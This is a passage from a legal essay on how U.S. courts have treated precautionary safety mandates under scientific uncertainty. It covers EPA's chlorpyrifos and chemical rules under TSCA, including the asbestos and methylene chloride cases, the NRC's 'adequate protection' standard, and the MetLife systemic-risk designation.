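EPA's explanation is one of the main differences from *Massachusetts*. In 2003 EPA did not claim that it was unable to judge whether greenhouse gases are dangerous. In 2012 it said expressly that it could not choose an acid rain standard, and listed the missing measurements. It also had a harder question to answer, because evidence that shows pollution is doing harm is often far too rough to show what limit would prevent it. Randolph also stressed that EPA was collecting the missing data, and he did not hold that it could keep inadequate standards and do nothing.

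Judge Randolph's decision fits less well with Judge Smith's footnote, which Randolph did not discuss. One way to reconcile them is to treat Smith's remark as unnecessary to the result, since EPA had not based its refusal to list lead on gaps in the science. The wording of section 109 may also help reconcile them, although Randolph did not rely on it. A health standard must allow an adequate margin of safety, which gives the Administrator a reason to choose the stricter of two uncertain figures. The provision on secondary standards covers "known or anticipated adverse effects" but does not mention a margin.

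The risk is that an agency that prefers delay will justify it with a long account of its data gaps. Randolph set no deadline for finishing the research and left EPA to assess the degree of uncertainty. The harm from waiting was limited in this case because Congress had created a separate acid rain program in 1990 and average sulfur dioxide concentrations had fallen by 78 percent since 1980.

### Chlorpyrifos and the burden of showing safety

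The public remained exposed in both air cases while EPA was deciding. Under food law, by contrast, food containing pesticide residue is illegal unless EPA has set a tolerance. EPA may set a tolerance, or "leave in effect" an old one, "only if" it finds that the permitted residue is safe, meaning a reasonable certainty of no harm.

Chlorpyrifos was the country's most widely used conventional insecticide in 2017. It interferes with an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and EPA had based its tolerances on the dose that reduces the enzyme's activity in red blood cells by 10 percent. In 2007 two environmental groups petitioned EPA to revoke every tolerance. They cited rodent experiments and a Columbia University study of children exposed to the insecticide before birth, which suggested that lower doses harm the developing brain.

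EPA gradually came to agree, and in 2015 it proposed revoking all the tolerances. In 2016 its scientific advisers accepted that there was evidence of harm below the old threshold, but all except one rejected EPA's use of umbilical cord blood to calculate a new one. EPA changed its method and then estimated that one- and two-year-olds were getting, from food alone, 140 times the exposure at which it becomes concerned. In 2017, under a new administration, EPA denied the petition. It called the science "unresolved" and did not find that the tolerances were safe. It wanted to keep studying the science during a general review of the pesticide under another statute, and that review could last until 2022.

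In the Ninth Circuit's *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Regan* (2021), Judge Rakoff held for a two-to-one majority that denying a petition to revoke a tolerance leaves the tolerance in effect, and that EPA may do this only if it finds the tolerance safe. Judge Bybee dissented. He thought the statute covered cases where the agency finds a tolerance safe or unsafe, but did not address cases where it cannot yet tell. In his view, EPA could rely on its last safety finding, from 2006, in the meantime.

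Rakoff replied that "Congress has excluded the middle, not this Court." He relied on the word "only" and on a separate duty to "ensure" a reasonable certainty of no harm to infants and children whenever EPA leaves a tolerance in effect. His reading seems better, at least once EPA's own assessment has undermined its earlier finding. The statutes therefore treat an undecided agency in opposite ways.

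| What EPA concludes | Car emissions, section 202 | Pesticide residue in food |
|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous | EPA must regulate | EPA must lower or revoke the tolerance |
| It is not dangerous | EPA need not regulate | The tolerance may stay |
| The evidence does not permit a judgment | EPA need not regulate, if it explains why | The tolerance may not stay |

Bybee's approach would have spared EPA from reopening its science whenever somebody filed a petition. Rakoff addressed this concern by letting EPA reject frivolous petitions and, if it has considered the new evidence, reaffirm an earlier finding without a full new assessment. A petitioner needs only "reasonable grounds" for a review. After that, the burden of persuasion falls on whoever claims the residue is safe. EPA could not meet that burden by asking for more research because, as Rakoff wrote, "It will always be possible to conduct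 additional studies." It also did not matter that nobody knew exactly how the insecticide harms the brain.

Rakoff also wrote that he would have deferred to EPA's science if it had found the tolerances safe. The burden therefore requires the agency to make a finding, but a court may still defer to an agency that finds a product safe on mixed evidence.

The Ninth Circuit gave EPA 60 days after its order took effect to either revoke the tolerances or modify them and find the modified ones safe. EPA revoked them all in August 2021. Farm groups and a manufacturer then sued in the Eighth Circuit, which canceled the revocation in November 2023 in *Red River Valley Sugarbeet Growers Association v. Regan*, with Judge Stras writing the opinion.

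The dispute was over which exposure EPA had to count. EPA must consider a person's "aggregate exposure", including all "anticipated" exposure through food. In 2020 it proposed to keep allowing chlorpyrifos on 11 crops in particular places, such as cherries in Michigan, because exposure from those uses alone would probably be safe. In 2021 it decided it could not, because farmers could still legally use the insecticide on other crops and it had to count those uses too. Suppose the safe total is 100 units, the 11 crops contribute 60 and all the others contribute 200. If EPA counts every crop, exposure is 260 and no tolerance is safe. If it revokes the tolerances for the other crops and counts only what remains, exposure is 60 and the tolerances for the 11 can stay.

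Stras held that "anticipated" exposure means expected exposure, and that EPA should have anticipated the effects of its own revocations. EPA had misunderstood its authority and so had never properly considered a partial ban. He accepted that every tolerance must be safe, and he left EPA free to choose a full ban again if it explained why, so the Eighth Circuit decision is compatible with the rule that doubt counts against the pesticide. But canceling the whole revocation also restored, at least until EPA acted again, tolerances that the agency had been unable to find safe. The ban had taken 14 years to obtain and lasted a little over two years. A requirement to prove safety works better if the statute also makes clear whether the agency should judge a product's uses together or separately.

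### Delay without an answer

EPA took almost ten years to rule on the chlorpyrifos petition, and ruled only because the Ninth Circuit had ordered it to. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", even if the agency has never formally refused to act.

Hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer, and workers inhale it when, for example, they weld stainless steel or do chrome plating. In 1993 the advocacy group Public Citizen and a union asked OSHA for a stricter limit. OSHA promised to propose a rule in 1995 but repeatedly postponed it. The petitioners sued in 1997, asking the court to order regular progress reports and keep the case open (Environmental Law Reporter, 1998). They lost because OSHA now promised a proposal by 1999. OSHA missed that date too, and they sued again.

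In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao* (2002), the Third Circuit found that OSHA had unreasonably delayed its chromium rule. According to Public Citizen, the judges criticized OSHA's "recalcitrance in the face of an admittedly grave risk". They recognized that the evidence might be imperfect and that a premature rule is undesirable, but thought it was too late for OSHA to claim that a rule would be premature. The Ninth Circuit quoted this passage in 2016 when it refused to give EPA another six months on chlorpyrifos. OSHA issued a stricter chromium limit in 2006.

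OSHA's admission that the risk was grave must have made the decision easier, but the petitioners still waited nine years and needed two lawsuits. A deadline also forces an agency to decide without controlling what it decides. In 2017, EPA met the Ninth Circuit's final deadline by denying the petition, explaining that it was ruling before the science was clear only because the court would not allow more time.

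## What changed when Congress rewrote the chemicals law after a defeat in court?

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) covers industrial chemicals that the pesticide, food and drug laws leave out. Its history offers a rough before-and-after test of statutory wording. Congress passed it in 1976, a federal appeals court threw out most of EPA's asbestos ban under it in 1991, and Congress rewrote its main provision in 2016. Congress was trying to undo EPA's loss, whereas it had reworded "endanger" in the Clean Air Act in 1977 to confirm a case that EPA had won.

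### The 1976 text

Section 6(a) required EPA to restrict a chemical if there was "a reasonable basis to conclude" that it "presents or will present an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". EPA could choose among remedies ranging from a warning label to a total ban, but it had to protect people "using the least burdensome requirements". It also had to consider the chemical's benefits, the available substitutes and the economic consequences, and a court could uphold its rule only if substantial evidence supported it.

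*From Microbes to Men*, a commentary written when the act was new, called these standards "precautionary" because a risk of harm was enough to trigger regulation. That described the trigger fairly, but the word "unreasonable" gave reason to weigh the risk against the cost of removing it, and "least burdensome" set a separate condition on the remedy.

### Ten years of work on asbestos

EPA announced in 1979 that it was considering asbestos rules under the act. It reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In July 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages, the last due in 1996. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later count for less than lives saved now. The cost would be $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes.

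Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith accepted that asbestos is dangerous, but objected mainly that EPA had compared a nearly complete ban only with no further regulation.

Suppose, for example, that stricter workplace controls would save 90 lives for $50 million, and a ban would save 100 lives for $300 million. The ban costs $3 million per life saved compared with doing nothing, but $25 million per additional life saved compared with the controls. Smith held that EPA had to start with the least burdensome option, estimate its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only if the milder one was inadequate. EPA had dismissed the intermediate options largely because none would reduce the risk to zero, but Smith wrote that Congress had not given EPA the task of eliminating all risk.

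He also thought some of the bans cost far too much. These are EPA's own estimates for the 13 years it studied:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |

Smith wrote in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more people over the same period than these three bans would save. EPA argued that the bans would also save lives after 2000, when its estimates ended. Smith replied that unquantified benefits may tip a close case but cannot outweigh costs this large.

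EPA's case was strongest for brakes, which accounted for roughly 102 of the 148 lives. Smith was tempted to uphold that part. But according to a study EPA had commissioned, replacing asbestos linings could make some cars harder to stop, and EPA had not worked out how many people might die in crashes as a result. It had also waited until after the public hearings to reveal that it had estimated exposure to some products by analogy with others.

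The Fifth Circuit canceled most of the rule but let EPA ban products no longer made in the country. EPA asked what this meant for the rule's first stage, and the court issued a clarification that November. The remaining ban covered five kinds of paper and felt, along with any new use of asbestos.

Smith's reading of "least burdensome" was reasonable, since an agency can hardly know that it has chosen the mildest adequate remedy without looking at milder ones. But it required a lot of work. EPA had already spent ten years on asbestos when the court ruled that it should have estimated costs and benefits for several more options, product by product.

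According to Rothschild (2024), EPA never again tried to use the power to prohibit a chemical after the ruling, and people long regarded the act as a dead letter. The ruling was probably not the only cause. GAO found in 2005 that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals under section 6, though about 62,000 were on the market when EPA began reviewing them. EPA had begun work on all five before it lost the asbestos case.

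### What Congress replaced and what it kept

The 2016 amendments rewrote the section almost phrase by phrase. The Second Circuit quotes several of the new phrases in *Labor Council v. EPA*, a 2021 decision on paint strippers.

| | 1976 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" | EPA "determines" that it "presents an unreasonable risk" |
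| Cost, when EPA judges the risk | not excluded | "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors" |
| People at special risk | not mentioned | includes risk to "a potentially exposed or susceptible subpopulation" |
| Circumstances EPA must assess | no defined term | the chemical's "conditions of use" |
| Amount of protection | enough "to protect adequately against such risk" | enough that the chemical "no longer presents such risk" |
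| Choice of remedy | "the least burdensome requirements" | EPA must "factor in" costs and benefits "to the extent practicable" |
| Timetable | no general deadline | three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to issue a rule, with limited extensions |
| Test in court | substantial evidence | substantial evidence |

Suppose ventilation costing $20 million and a ban costing $100 million would each remove the unreasonable risk from a solvent. EPA had to choose ventilation under the 1976 text, but the 2016 text lets it choose either, as long as it considers the costs and explains its choice. If ventilation would leave an unreasonable risk, EPA must now go further whatever the cost, unless it grants a temporary exemption for a critical use. Before EPA bans a use, it must also consider whether feasible substitutes will be available, a question similar to the one about brakes.

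The Fifth Circuit still reads section 6 as requiring EPA to weigh costs. In 2024 it canceled two EPA orders that would have stopped a company from making plastic containers by a process it had used since 1983. EPA had issued the orders under section 5, which covers new chemicals and new uses. The court held that EPA was trying to avoid the cost-benefit analysis that section 6 requires for an ongoing use, according to Mondaq's *EPA Exceeds Statutory Authority In PFAS Fluorination Case* (2024).

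Congress did not define "unreasonable risk". Without weighing cost, it is hard to say what makes a risk unreasonable, and Judge Bork had left a similar problem unsolved when he told EPA to decide which risks are "acceptable". Congress also added no margin of safety, and it made the standard for acting slightly less precautionary. A chemical must now "present" an unreasonable risk, whereas EPA previously needed only a reasonable basis to conclude that it did or would. The amendments addressed the objections to the asbestos ban about cost and alternatives, but they gave EPA little new support for acting on uncertain science.

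### Methylene chloride

Methylene chloride is a solvent in many paint strippers, and its fumes can kill quickly. In 2019 EPA banned selling these strippers to consumers. The Second Circuit rejected challenges to the rule from industry and environmental groups in 2021, but neither had disputed the danger. Industry objected to limits on sales by retailers, as Reuters' *2nd Circ. denies challenges to ban on deadly paint remover* reported, and environmental groups wanted the ban to cover commercial users too. EPA had also relied on a risk assessment from before the amendments. At the start of 2026, nine and a half years after Congress passed the amendments, no court had decided a challenge to a rule that followed the new evaluation process, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *What to Expect Under TSCA in 2026*.

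The Fifth Circuit issued the first such ruling on September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. It concerned a 2024 rule that banned 40 uses of methylene chloride and set strict exposure limits for the other 13. A unanimous panel canceled the whole rule and the finding of risk behind it.

Two of the court's objections were based on "conditions of use", a term Congress had introduced in 2016. In 2020 EPA had evaluated 53 uses separately and found an unreasonable risk in 47. In 2022, under a new administration, it made one finding for the chemical as a whole, which allowed it to regulate all 53. The court held that EPA must judge each use. EPA had also assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, although companies had submitted evidence that theirs did. The court found that assumption unsupported, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026). The 2016 amendments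 were meant to help EPA, but they also gave its opponents new text to rely on.

The court's other main objection was that EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable. It contrasted the chemicals law with the Clean Air Act and wrote that "TSCA's text does not authorize anything like a precautionary or lowest possible risk principle", as quoted in Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA’s TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*. The court said "unreasonable risk" was a "prudential baseline" set by the statute rather than a finding of fact, so after *Loper Bright* it did not have to defer to EPA's reading of the phrase.

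EPA's limit for short exposures was 16 parts per million, compared with OSHA's 125. EPA based it on an experiment on twelve people and did not adequately explain why it set other studies aside. EPA also started from an early sign of harm instead of the harm itself. Chemical Processing's *EPA’s Methylene Chloride Ruling Overturned* quotes Judge Edith Jones, who wrote the opinion, calling the resulting risk "exaggerated".

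Jones was right that section 6 contains nothing like "an adequate margin of safety", and a court can strike down a rule over an unexplained choice among studies whatever the statute's wording. Her objection to relying on early signs of harm is less convincing, because Judge Wright let OSHA act on the early effects of lead under a statute that also lacked such a phrase. Congress had also told EPA to consider susceptible people, and an experiment on twelve volunteers is likely to miss many of them.

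The decision brings back part of the old "least burdensome" test through words Congress left in place. Both versions of section 6(a) allow restrictions only "to the extent necessary". The court read this phrase to require substantial evidence that a ban is necessary to remove a particular unreasonable risk, and it found that EPA had not seriously considered feasible alternatives. EPA no longer has to work through every milder option in order, but it still has to show why a milder one would not be enough.

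The parties have until December 14, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

### Asbestos in the same court again

In March 2024 EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. The challenge to this ban also went to the Fifth Circuit. In 2025 EPA asked the judges to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule, but by the argument in June 2026 it was defending the ban. According to the Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026), one of the challengers, EPA's lawyer told the court that if the act does not allow a ban on asbestos, it is hard to see what chemical it would allow EPA to ban.

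On November 19, 2026, Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed every petition without deciding whether the act allows the ban. No challenger had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The industry associations had not identified any injured member in their opening brief. The unions and health groups, which wanted a stricter rule, had not shown that their members faced a sufficiently definite and imminent harm. EPA did not raise standing at first, and the court did so a few days before argument.

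Gelman (2026) notes in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this is the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeals court challenge. The case involved the same mineral and the same court as the earlier defeat, so it would have been the closest thing to a controlled test of the new wording, but the ban survived for reasons unrelated to that wording. In a footnote, Engelhardt declined to discuss what *East Fork* means for later cases.

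The ban also leaves out asbestos already in buildings. EPA had tried to exclude such "legacy uses" from its evaluations, but the Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that they are conditions of use (EPA, 2021). EPA therefore evaluated them separately.

### Why the comparison is a weak one

Only one appeals court has ruled on the merits of a rule made through the full 2016 process, the same court that canceled the 1989 ban. Other judges might have been more receptive both times. The law on judicial deference to agencies and EPA's records also differed between the two decisions. In 1991 EPA had failed to study milder options, while in 2026 its main problems were the studies it chose and its decision to judge the chemical as a whole.

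The change of administration also weakened EPA's defense of the methylene chloride rule. The agency's new leadership defended the rule in March 2025, but in May it told the court that it would no longer defend two of EPA's earlier positions, as Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reported. EPA later proposed to abandon the whole-chemical approach in its own regulations. The panel might have rejected that approach anyway, but EPA was giving it little reason to uphold it.

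Substantial-evidence review can also help people who want more regulation. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back EPA's rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some routes of exposure unregulated, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The same court overturned a trial judge's finding that fluoride in drinking water poses an unreasonable risk, but it did so because of how he had run the case.

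The clearest effect of the amendments is that EPA is using the law again. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell counts 38 chemicals in evaluation or rulemaking, though EPA is behind on the deadlines Congress set. It is less clear whether the resulting rules will last. EPA plans to replace its 2024 rule on the dry-cleaning solvent perchloroethylene, and the Fifth Circuit has paused the challenge to that rule. A challenge to the rule on another solvent, trichloroethylene, is before the Third Circuit, which does not have to follow *East Fork*.

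## How have courts treated mandates aimed at rare disasters?

In the methylene chloride case, EPA and its opponents could argue over an experiment on twelve people, but nobody can run an experiment on a reactor meltdown or the collapse of a giant insurer. For a pollutant, researchers can often draw a dose-response curve, which relates exposure to harm, and the legal fight is about the curve's lower end. They can't draw one for a rare disaster, because it may have happened only once or twice, under conditions that no longer exist, or never.

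Years of safe operation give only a rough estimate of how often a rare disaster will happen. Suppose a country's reactors have run for a combined 4,000 years and one core has melted. The best estimate is one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, but a true rate anywhere from one per 700 to one per 160,000 reactor-years is compatible with that record at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

Engineers try to do better with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each safety device fails, and multiply. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the core melts only if two emergency pumps then fail, each of which fails 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is

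1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

This assumes that the pumps fail independently. If a tenth of the failures are caused by something that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the accident becomes about ten times as likely. Some of these figures come from tests and near misses, and the rest come from engineers' judgment. Financial regulators have an even harder job, because investors react to one another's fears and to the regulators.

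### Building first and proving safety later

Under section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the government may license a reactor only if the reactor will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The act does not define "adequate protection". The Atomic Energy Commission applied the phrase until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over.

In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a construction permit even though its own safety advisers were "at best noncommittal" about the design. Three labor unions objected. After long hearings, the Commission found "reasonable assurance" that a reactor of this general type could run there without undue risk. It admitted that nobody had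 positively ruled out a significant release of radioactive material, and said it would settle that question before letting the reactor operate.

The D.C. Circuit canceled the permit because it thought the Commission needed to make the full safety finding before construction began. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), seven U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Brennan found nothing in the act about how certain the Commission had to be at the permit stage, so he deferred to the Commission's reading, as courts customarily did with agencies. Reactor design was changing fast, and the builders might solve existing problems during construction. A congressional committee had also heard repeatedly about the practice of issuing permits before the full finding and hadn't objected.

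The unions feared that the Commission would never refuse a license once the company had invested heavily. Brennan answered that the law barred the Commission from considering that investment, and that he could not assume it would break the law. Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, thought this naive. He wrote that once millions are spent, the momentum is on the applicant's side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Later experience partly supports him. In 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, but an appeal board reopened the matter and the plant received its license that year.

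Fermi 1, the reactor near Detroit, began operating in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. Both the unions, which had warned of the danger, and the company, which had defended its safeguards, could claim to have been right. Anyone who estimates the American meltdown rate from past events has to decide whether to count this accident.

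The NRC later created a single license covering both construction and conditional operation. The D.C. Circuit upheld this procedure, which limits what the NRC reconsiders after construction (*Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). The change partly answers Douglas's objection because the main safety decision now comes when little money is at stake, but it leaves less room to act on what the builders learn.

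The courts have also let the regulator decide which disasters count. In the D.C. Circuit's *Paul Siegel v. Atomic Energy Comm'n & United States of Am* (1968), a Florida man argued that reactors planned near Miami should be able to withstand an enemy attack. The court let the Commission leave defense against such attacks to the military, and observed that Congress had given the Commission unusually broad responsibility with few instructions. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in 2009, when Public Citizen complained that the NRC did not require plants to defend against aircraft attacks.

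### Cost and the two levels of protection

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes orders a licensed plant to add safety equipment, which it calls a backfit. The commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident thought the NRC's backfitting rule let the agency neglect old plants, while other official critics said the NRC ordered changes without regard to cost. In 1985 the NRC decided to require a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the benefit justified the cost. It made exceptions for backfits needed to prevent "undue risk", its usual term for a lack of adequate protection, but added that the exceptions did not cover new interpretations of that term.

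Judge Mikva (1987), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, canceled the rule but rejected the claim by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, that the act forbids the NRC to consider cost at all. He found two levels of protection in the act. Section 182(a) requires adequate protection, and the NRC may not consider cost when it defines or enforces that standard. Section 161 lets the NRC go further and order measures that "minimize danger to life or property". Since the NRC need not use that power, it may weigh costs when it does. The same court divided a safety decision in a similar way that summer in the vinyl chloride case.

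Suppose a new study shows that a river could flood a nuclear plant's emergency generators. If the NRC concludes that the plant needs a $50 million wall to be adequately safe, it must order the wall regardless of cost. If the plant is already adequately safe and the wall would make it safer, the NRC may consider whether the improvement is worth $50 million. The 1985 rule was flawed because the NRC intended to apply the cost test even when new knowledge led it to redefine adequate safety.

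Mikva relied on the act's silence about cost, and on a 1973 decision in which the Atomic Energy Commission had reasoned that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". Judge Williams agreed with the result but objected that the NRC had never claimed a power to consider cost under section 182(a), so the court did not need to rule that it lacked one. He imagined an energy shortage so severe that closing reactors would kill more people than running them. Ignoring cost in such a shortage would turn the act into "a virtual 'suicide pact.'" This is a fair objection to an absolute rule, but Mikva also held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk, which gives the NRC some room to avoid that result.

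The NRC tried again in 1988 with a rule that expressly barred it from considering cost when defining, redefining or enforcing adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that this restriction meant little without "objective criteria" for telling necessary measures from optional ones. Judge Mikva (1989), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, upheld the rule even though it contained no such criteria, but left the group free to challenge later uses of it. Under the ruling, the NRC may decide case by case what "adequate protection" means.

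If the NRC finds a measure too expensive, it can call the existing protection adequate and then weigh the cost openly. An outsider would have trouble proving that cost had influenced the finding of adequacy. The division between the two steps can also favor safety. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators ready. It classed the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the equipment was worth its price.

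### Safety goals that do not define safety

The NRC did have some numbers. In a 1986 policy statement it set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than a tenth of one percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people living near a plant already face, with a parallel goal for fatal cancer. An American's chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the first goal works out at

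0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

Nobody can observe a rate that low, so the NRC's staff uses a substitute standard, under which a plant should suffer serious core damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If each of 95 reactors barely met that standard, the country could expect serious core damage about once a century. The 4,000 reactor-years in the earlier example could not show whether plants were meeting it, because rates well above and well below 1 in 10,000 are consistent with that record.

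The D.C. Circuit did not base either backfitting decision on these goals. The NRC treats them as aims, so a plant that misses one is not automatically unsafe under the law. They also measure the risk to an individual near the plant, which is a poor guide to how many people an accident might force from their homes. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1987 that the NRC relied too heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, but the court canceled the rule on other grounds without ruling on that argument.

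The wording of section 182(a) did not change in 2025 or 2026, but the NRC came under more pressure to ease its regulation of nuclear power. A 2024 law had already required it to adopt a mission statement saying that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations, decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, and reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk. He also told it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, and to issue final rules by November 2026.

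A President cannot amend a statute by order. Under Mikva's first decision, the NRC may weigh the benefits of nuclear power when it considers measures beyond adequate protection, but not when it decides what protection is adequate. But courts have largely let the NRC determine what level of protection meets that standard. If the NRC now concluded on technical grounds that less protection is adequate, and explained why, a challenger would find little support in these cases.

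### MetLife

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of federal financial regulators headed by the Treasury Secretary. Under section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the council may place a company that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". The council must consider ten listed factors, including the company's debts and its ties to other large firms, and any other "risk-related factors" it deems appropriate. If the company sues, the court may review only whether the decision was arbitrary and capricious.

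In 2012, after public comment, the council published guidance on how it would use this power. It would find a threat only if the damage to financial markets would be "sufficiently severe to inflict significant damage on the broader economy". It also grouped the statutory factors into six categories. Three, including size, would measure how far a company's distress might spread, and the other three, including heavy borrowing, would measure how vulnerable the company was to distress.

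In December 2014 the council voted nine to one to designate MetLife, the largest American life insurer, which had sent it more than 21,000 pages of material. The dissenter held the only voting seat that Congress had reserved for an insurance expert. Judge Collyer canceled the designation in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

The council had refused to consider how likely MetLife was to get into trouble. It now claimed that all six categories concerned only the effects of distress, and that estimating a probability would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" threshold. That is a sensible reading of the statute, which concerns what would happen if the company were in distress. Collyer did not deny that the council could interpret the statute. But the council had promised in its guidance to assess vulnerability, and she held that it could not drop that promise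 while insisting that nothing had changed.

Collyer also found that the council had never estimated the losses that MetLife's distress would cause. It added up other firms' exposures to MetLife and repeated that the firms "could sustain losses". Suppose MetLife owed a bank $10 billion, secured by $9 billion in bonds. If MetLife defaulted, the bank would directly lose about $1 billion, though selling the bonds in a hurry might push down prices and hurt others. The council would have counted the full $10 billion as well as the danger from the sale, without estimating either the bank's actual loss or the sale's effect on others. "[A] summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction," she wrote. Courts had struck down OSHA's first benzene limit for much the same reason.

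Collyer's remaining ground was that the council had deliberately ignored cost. She relied on the word "appropriate" in the catch-all factor and on the Supreme Court's reading of that word in *Michigan v. EPA*. The factor covers only "risk-related" matters, but she reasoned that billions of dollars in compliance costs might themselves make MetLife more fragile. This is the weakest part of her opinion, because that reasoning might justify asking whether regulation would weaken the company, but she went on to ask whether designation did "significantly more harm than good", a much wider question. She also required the council to consider cost even though the statute did not mention it, while Mikva had treated a similar omission in the nuclear statute as a reason to forbid considering cost.

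When the court unsealed the opinion, Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reported that the government had promised to appeal. The government did so, but the next administration dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court has reviewed Collyer's reasoning. Later that year the council lifted its designation of Prudential, the last company still designated.

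The council's guidance has since changed with the party in power. In 2019 the council committed to estimating both the likelihood of distress and the costs and benefits of a designation, and to trying to regulate risky activities across an industry before singling out a company. In November 2023 it withdrew those commitments. This time it acknowledged the change and gave reasons, which answers Collyer's objection about broken promises but not her objection about cost. The 2023 guidance may not last either. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the council would put more weight on economic growth and removing regulatory burdens.

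### Why the NRC had more room

"Adequate protection" and "could pose a threat" are about equally open-ended, and neither law requires proof that a disaster is likely, so the difference in how courts treated them must come mostly from something else. Dodd-Frank lists factors, which gives a judge more to check than the Atomic Energy Act does, but the list mattered mainly because Collyer relied on the word "appropriate" in its catch-all. She did not find that the council had skipped any of the ten specific factors.

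The council's own promises better explain its loss. Two of Collyer's three grounds depended on the guidance, and the NRC has also lost when it broke its own rules. In 1986 the Ninth Circuit held that the NRC had violated its regulations by changing the Diablo Canyon plant's license to allow more spent fuel in its storage pools without first holding a hearing, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). But the NRC had promised very little on the central question of how safe is safe enough. It kept its numerical goals out of the legal standard, so nobody could hold it to them in court. This gives agencies an awkward incentive to explain less, since the council described its standard in more detail and so gave its opponents more grounds for a challenge.

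The NRC's technical expertise also helped it. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court let the NRC assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation, ending what Environmental Law Reporter (1983) described as over ten years of rulemaking and litigation. The Court said that judges should be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The stability council has no comparable staff of its own, but it borrows people from its member agencies, which include the Federal Reserve, an institution with considerable expertise in financial crises. Collyer never suggested that the council lacked expertise.

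The NRC's expertise has not always been enough to win in court. In 1989 the Third Circuit held that finding a plant adequately safe does not excuse the NRC from studying its environmental effects, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC* (1989). In *New York v. NRC* (2012) the D.C. Circuit rejected the agency's study of long-term waste storage, partly because the study dismissed fires in spent fuel pools as too unlikely without examining how bad one would be. The court would have allowed the agency to skip that examination only if the probability of a fire was effectively zero. Both rulings came under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study a danger but not to prevent it.

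The largest difference is probably who was suing. A reactor cannot run without a license, and the applicant has to satisfy the NRC, so the people who go to court are usually neighbors, unions or advocacy groups who think the NRC has been too lenient. MetLife was already a lawful business when the council singled it out for new burdens, and it sued to escape them. In *Power Reactor*, the cases about attacks on reactors and the second backfitting case, courts deferred to the regulator and so accepted a risk that the challengers wanted removed. These decisions therefore offer only indirect support for an agency that wants to impose costly precautions on an unwilling industry. They do suggest that such an agency would be in a stronger position if a company needed a license before creating the danger.

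## Do these mandates survive the Supreme Court's newer limits on agencies?

Many of the decisions in favor of precaution were made when judges deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. It has also required agencies to consider cost under some statutes and to have clear authorization from Congress for their largest decisions. Several justices would also sharply limit what Congress may delegate to agencies. Precaution mandates have mostly survived, though some phrases have fared better than others. The most direct constitutional challenge to "adequate margin of safety" came early, over EPA's 1997 limits on ozone and fine particles.

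### How much is too much?

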